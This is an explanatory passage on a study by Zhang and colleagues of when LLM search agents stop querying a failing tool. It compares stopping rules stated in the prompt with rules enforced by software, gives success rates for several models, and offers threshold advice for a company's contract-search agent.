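Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step. Suppose two runs have each received four results. In one, the agent judged all four useless. In the other, it judged the second useful and the last two useless. If the agent responds to an unbroken run of failures, it should answer more often in the first case. The time-matched contrast is

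Δ = Σ_t w_t (a_t − b_t) / Σ_t w_t

where a_t is the share of decisions to answer after t results that the agent judged useless without exception, and b_t is the share when the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful. The weight w_t is larger for steps with many cases of both kinds, and t runs from 3 to 6.

An agent that stops by the clock or at its deadline has a contrast of zero, since a_t and b_t are equal. A positive contrast means the agent stops in response to the run of useless results, and a negative one means it stops more often when it has found something useful, which can be sensible. Zhang and colleagues separated the two influences in a further analysis and found that each additional useless result lowered by 1 to 2 percentage points the chance that an unaided 7- or 8-billion-parameter agent would answer, so it did not push these agents towards stopping.

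### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

The researchers then tried to make the agents stop. They told the agents that they could answer from memory, that they had eight actions, that each call had a price, or that they should answer after five useless results in a row. In another condition, the software enforced the last rule by allowing the agent only to answer after five such results. The table gives average success over the six patterns of failure, with the contrast in brackets.

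| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 26.3% (−0.02) | 44.8% (−0.06) | 50.9% (−0.07) |
| May answer from memory | 26.9% (−0.19) | 42.3% (−0.32) | 51.7% (+0.01) |
| Budget stated | 31.2% (−0.10) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 58.1% (0.00) |
| Price per call stated | 31.7% (−0.17) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 57.5% (+0.09) |
| Stopping rule stated | 26.7% (+0.09) | 43.9% (−0.18) | 52.6% (+0.08) |
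| Stopping rule enforced | 32.8% (+0.37) | 47.4% (+0.33) | 57.2% (+0.33) |

Llama and Qwen3-32B partly followed the stated rule, while Qwen3-8B did not follow it at all. Showing the smaller agents a running count of their own "useless" judgements did not make them use it to decide when to stop.

The software produces any positive contrast under the enforced rule, so that contrast is not a finding. The comparison with the stated budget is more informative. For all three models in the table, success rates differed by less than two points between these conditions, so an auditor who saw only those rates could not have told the conditions apart, even though the agents stopped for different reasons.

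Doubling the budget to 16 actions did separate them. When the tool failed throughout, Llama and Qwen3-8B with a stated budget typically answered at the 16th action instead of the eighth, making about twice as many calls with no more success. Under the enforced rule, both still answered at the sixth action. The company could run the same test by giving its agent 800 turns instead of 400. If the final sample justified stopping under the 400-turn limit, raising the limit alone should not change when the agent stops.

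The enforced rule did not always give the best results. Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.8% with a stated budget and 23.7% under the enforced rule, because its main fault was answering too early. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 66.3% with a stated price on 200 questions and 61.1% under the enforced rule, although a fix for badly formatted actions favoured the first figure. Part of the rule's benefit came from the mere act of stopping. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rule added 4.5 points over no help, but only 1.1 over a version given random judgements at the same rate.

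Zhang and colleagues registered the contrast as their main measure before running the agents on 300 new questions. They kept the registration in their own append-only document rather than an outside registry, so readers have to trust its dates. All 19 tests passed. The contrast was between −0.09 and −0.03 without help and between +0.30 and +0.35 under the enforced rule. The rule also raised success by 3.0 to 6.1 points.

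Larger models may need the rule less. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided agent whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Real search tools also fail in less obvious ways. When false results were on the same topic as the question, agents recognised 84 to 97% of them as useless, and they answered after five false results in a row on 2 to 23% of questions.

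### A source about to recover

An enforced rule can end a search just before the tool starts working again. When the tool worked throughout or recovered after at most three failures, the results ruled out a loss of more than five points in 18 of 20 comparisons. When it recovered after four failures, they ruled out such a loss for three of the four models. When it recovered after five, the rule forced agents to answer just before they would have received the first real result. Success fell from 41.0% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.7% to 29.0% for Qwen3-32B. The two weaker models lost nothing, but they rarely succeeded in that situation even without the rule.

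Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five using practice questions in which every temporary failure lasted three results or fewer. A company should therefore set its threshold from the lengths of past outages in its own search tool, and record the number with the policy. With a higher threshold, the agent wastes more calls on sources that stay down, and with a lower one it abandons more sources that would have recovered.

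What the software makes the agent do next also matters. An agent can sometimes answer questions about Wikipedia from memory, but not questions about the company's contracts. In another experiment, the software disabled the failing tool after five useless results and left the agent a second tool that worked. When the first tool failed throughout, this raised Llama's success rate from 5.0% to 22.3% and Qwen3-8B's from 36.7% to 47.7%. For the contract search, the equivalent would be to switch to a backup index or report that the archive is unavailable.

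Five useless results are a reason to leave a source, but they do not show that a list is complete. If the agent searches for five of the six wordings and finds nothing, the sixth may still retrieve every qualifying contract. The software should have separate rules for leaving a source and for treating the list as complete, and it should accept the final list only after a lawyer has read the random sample.
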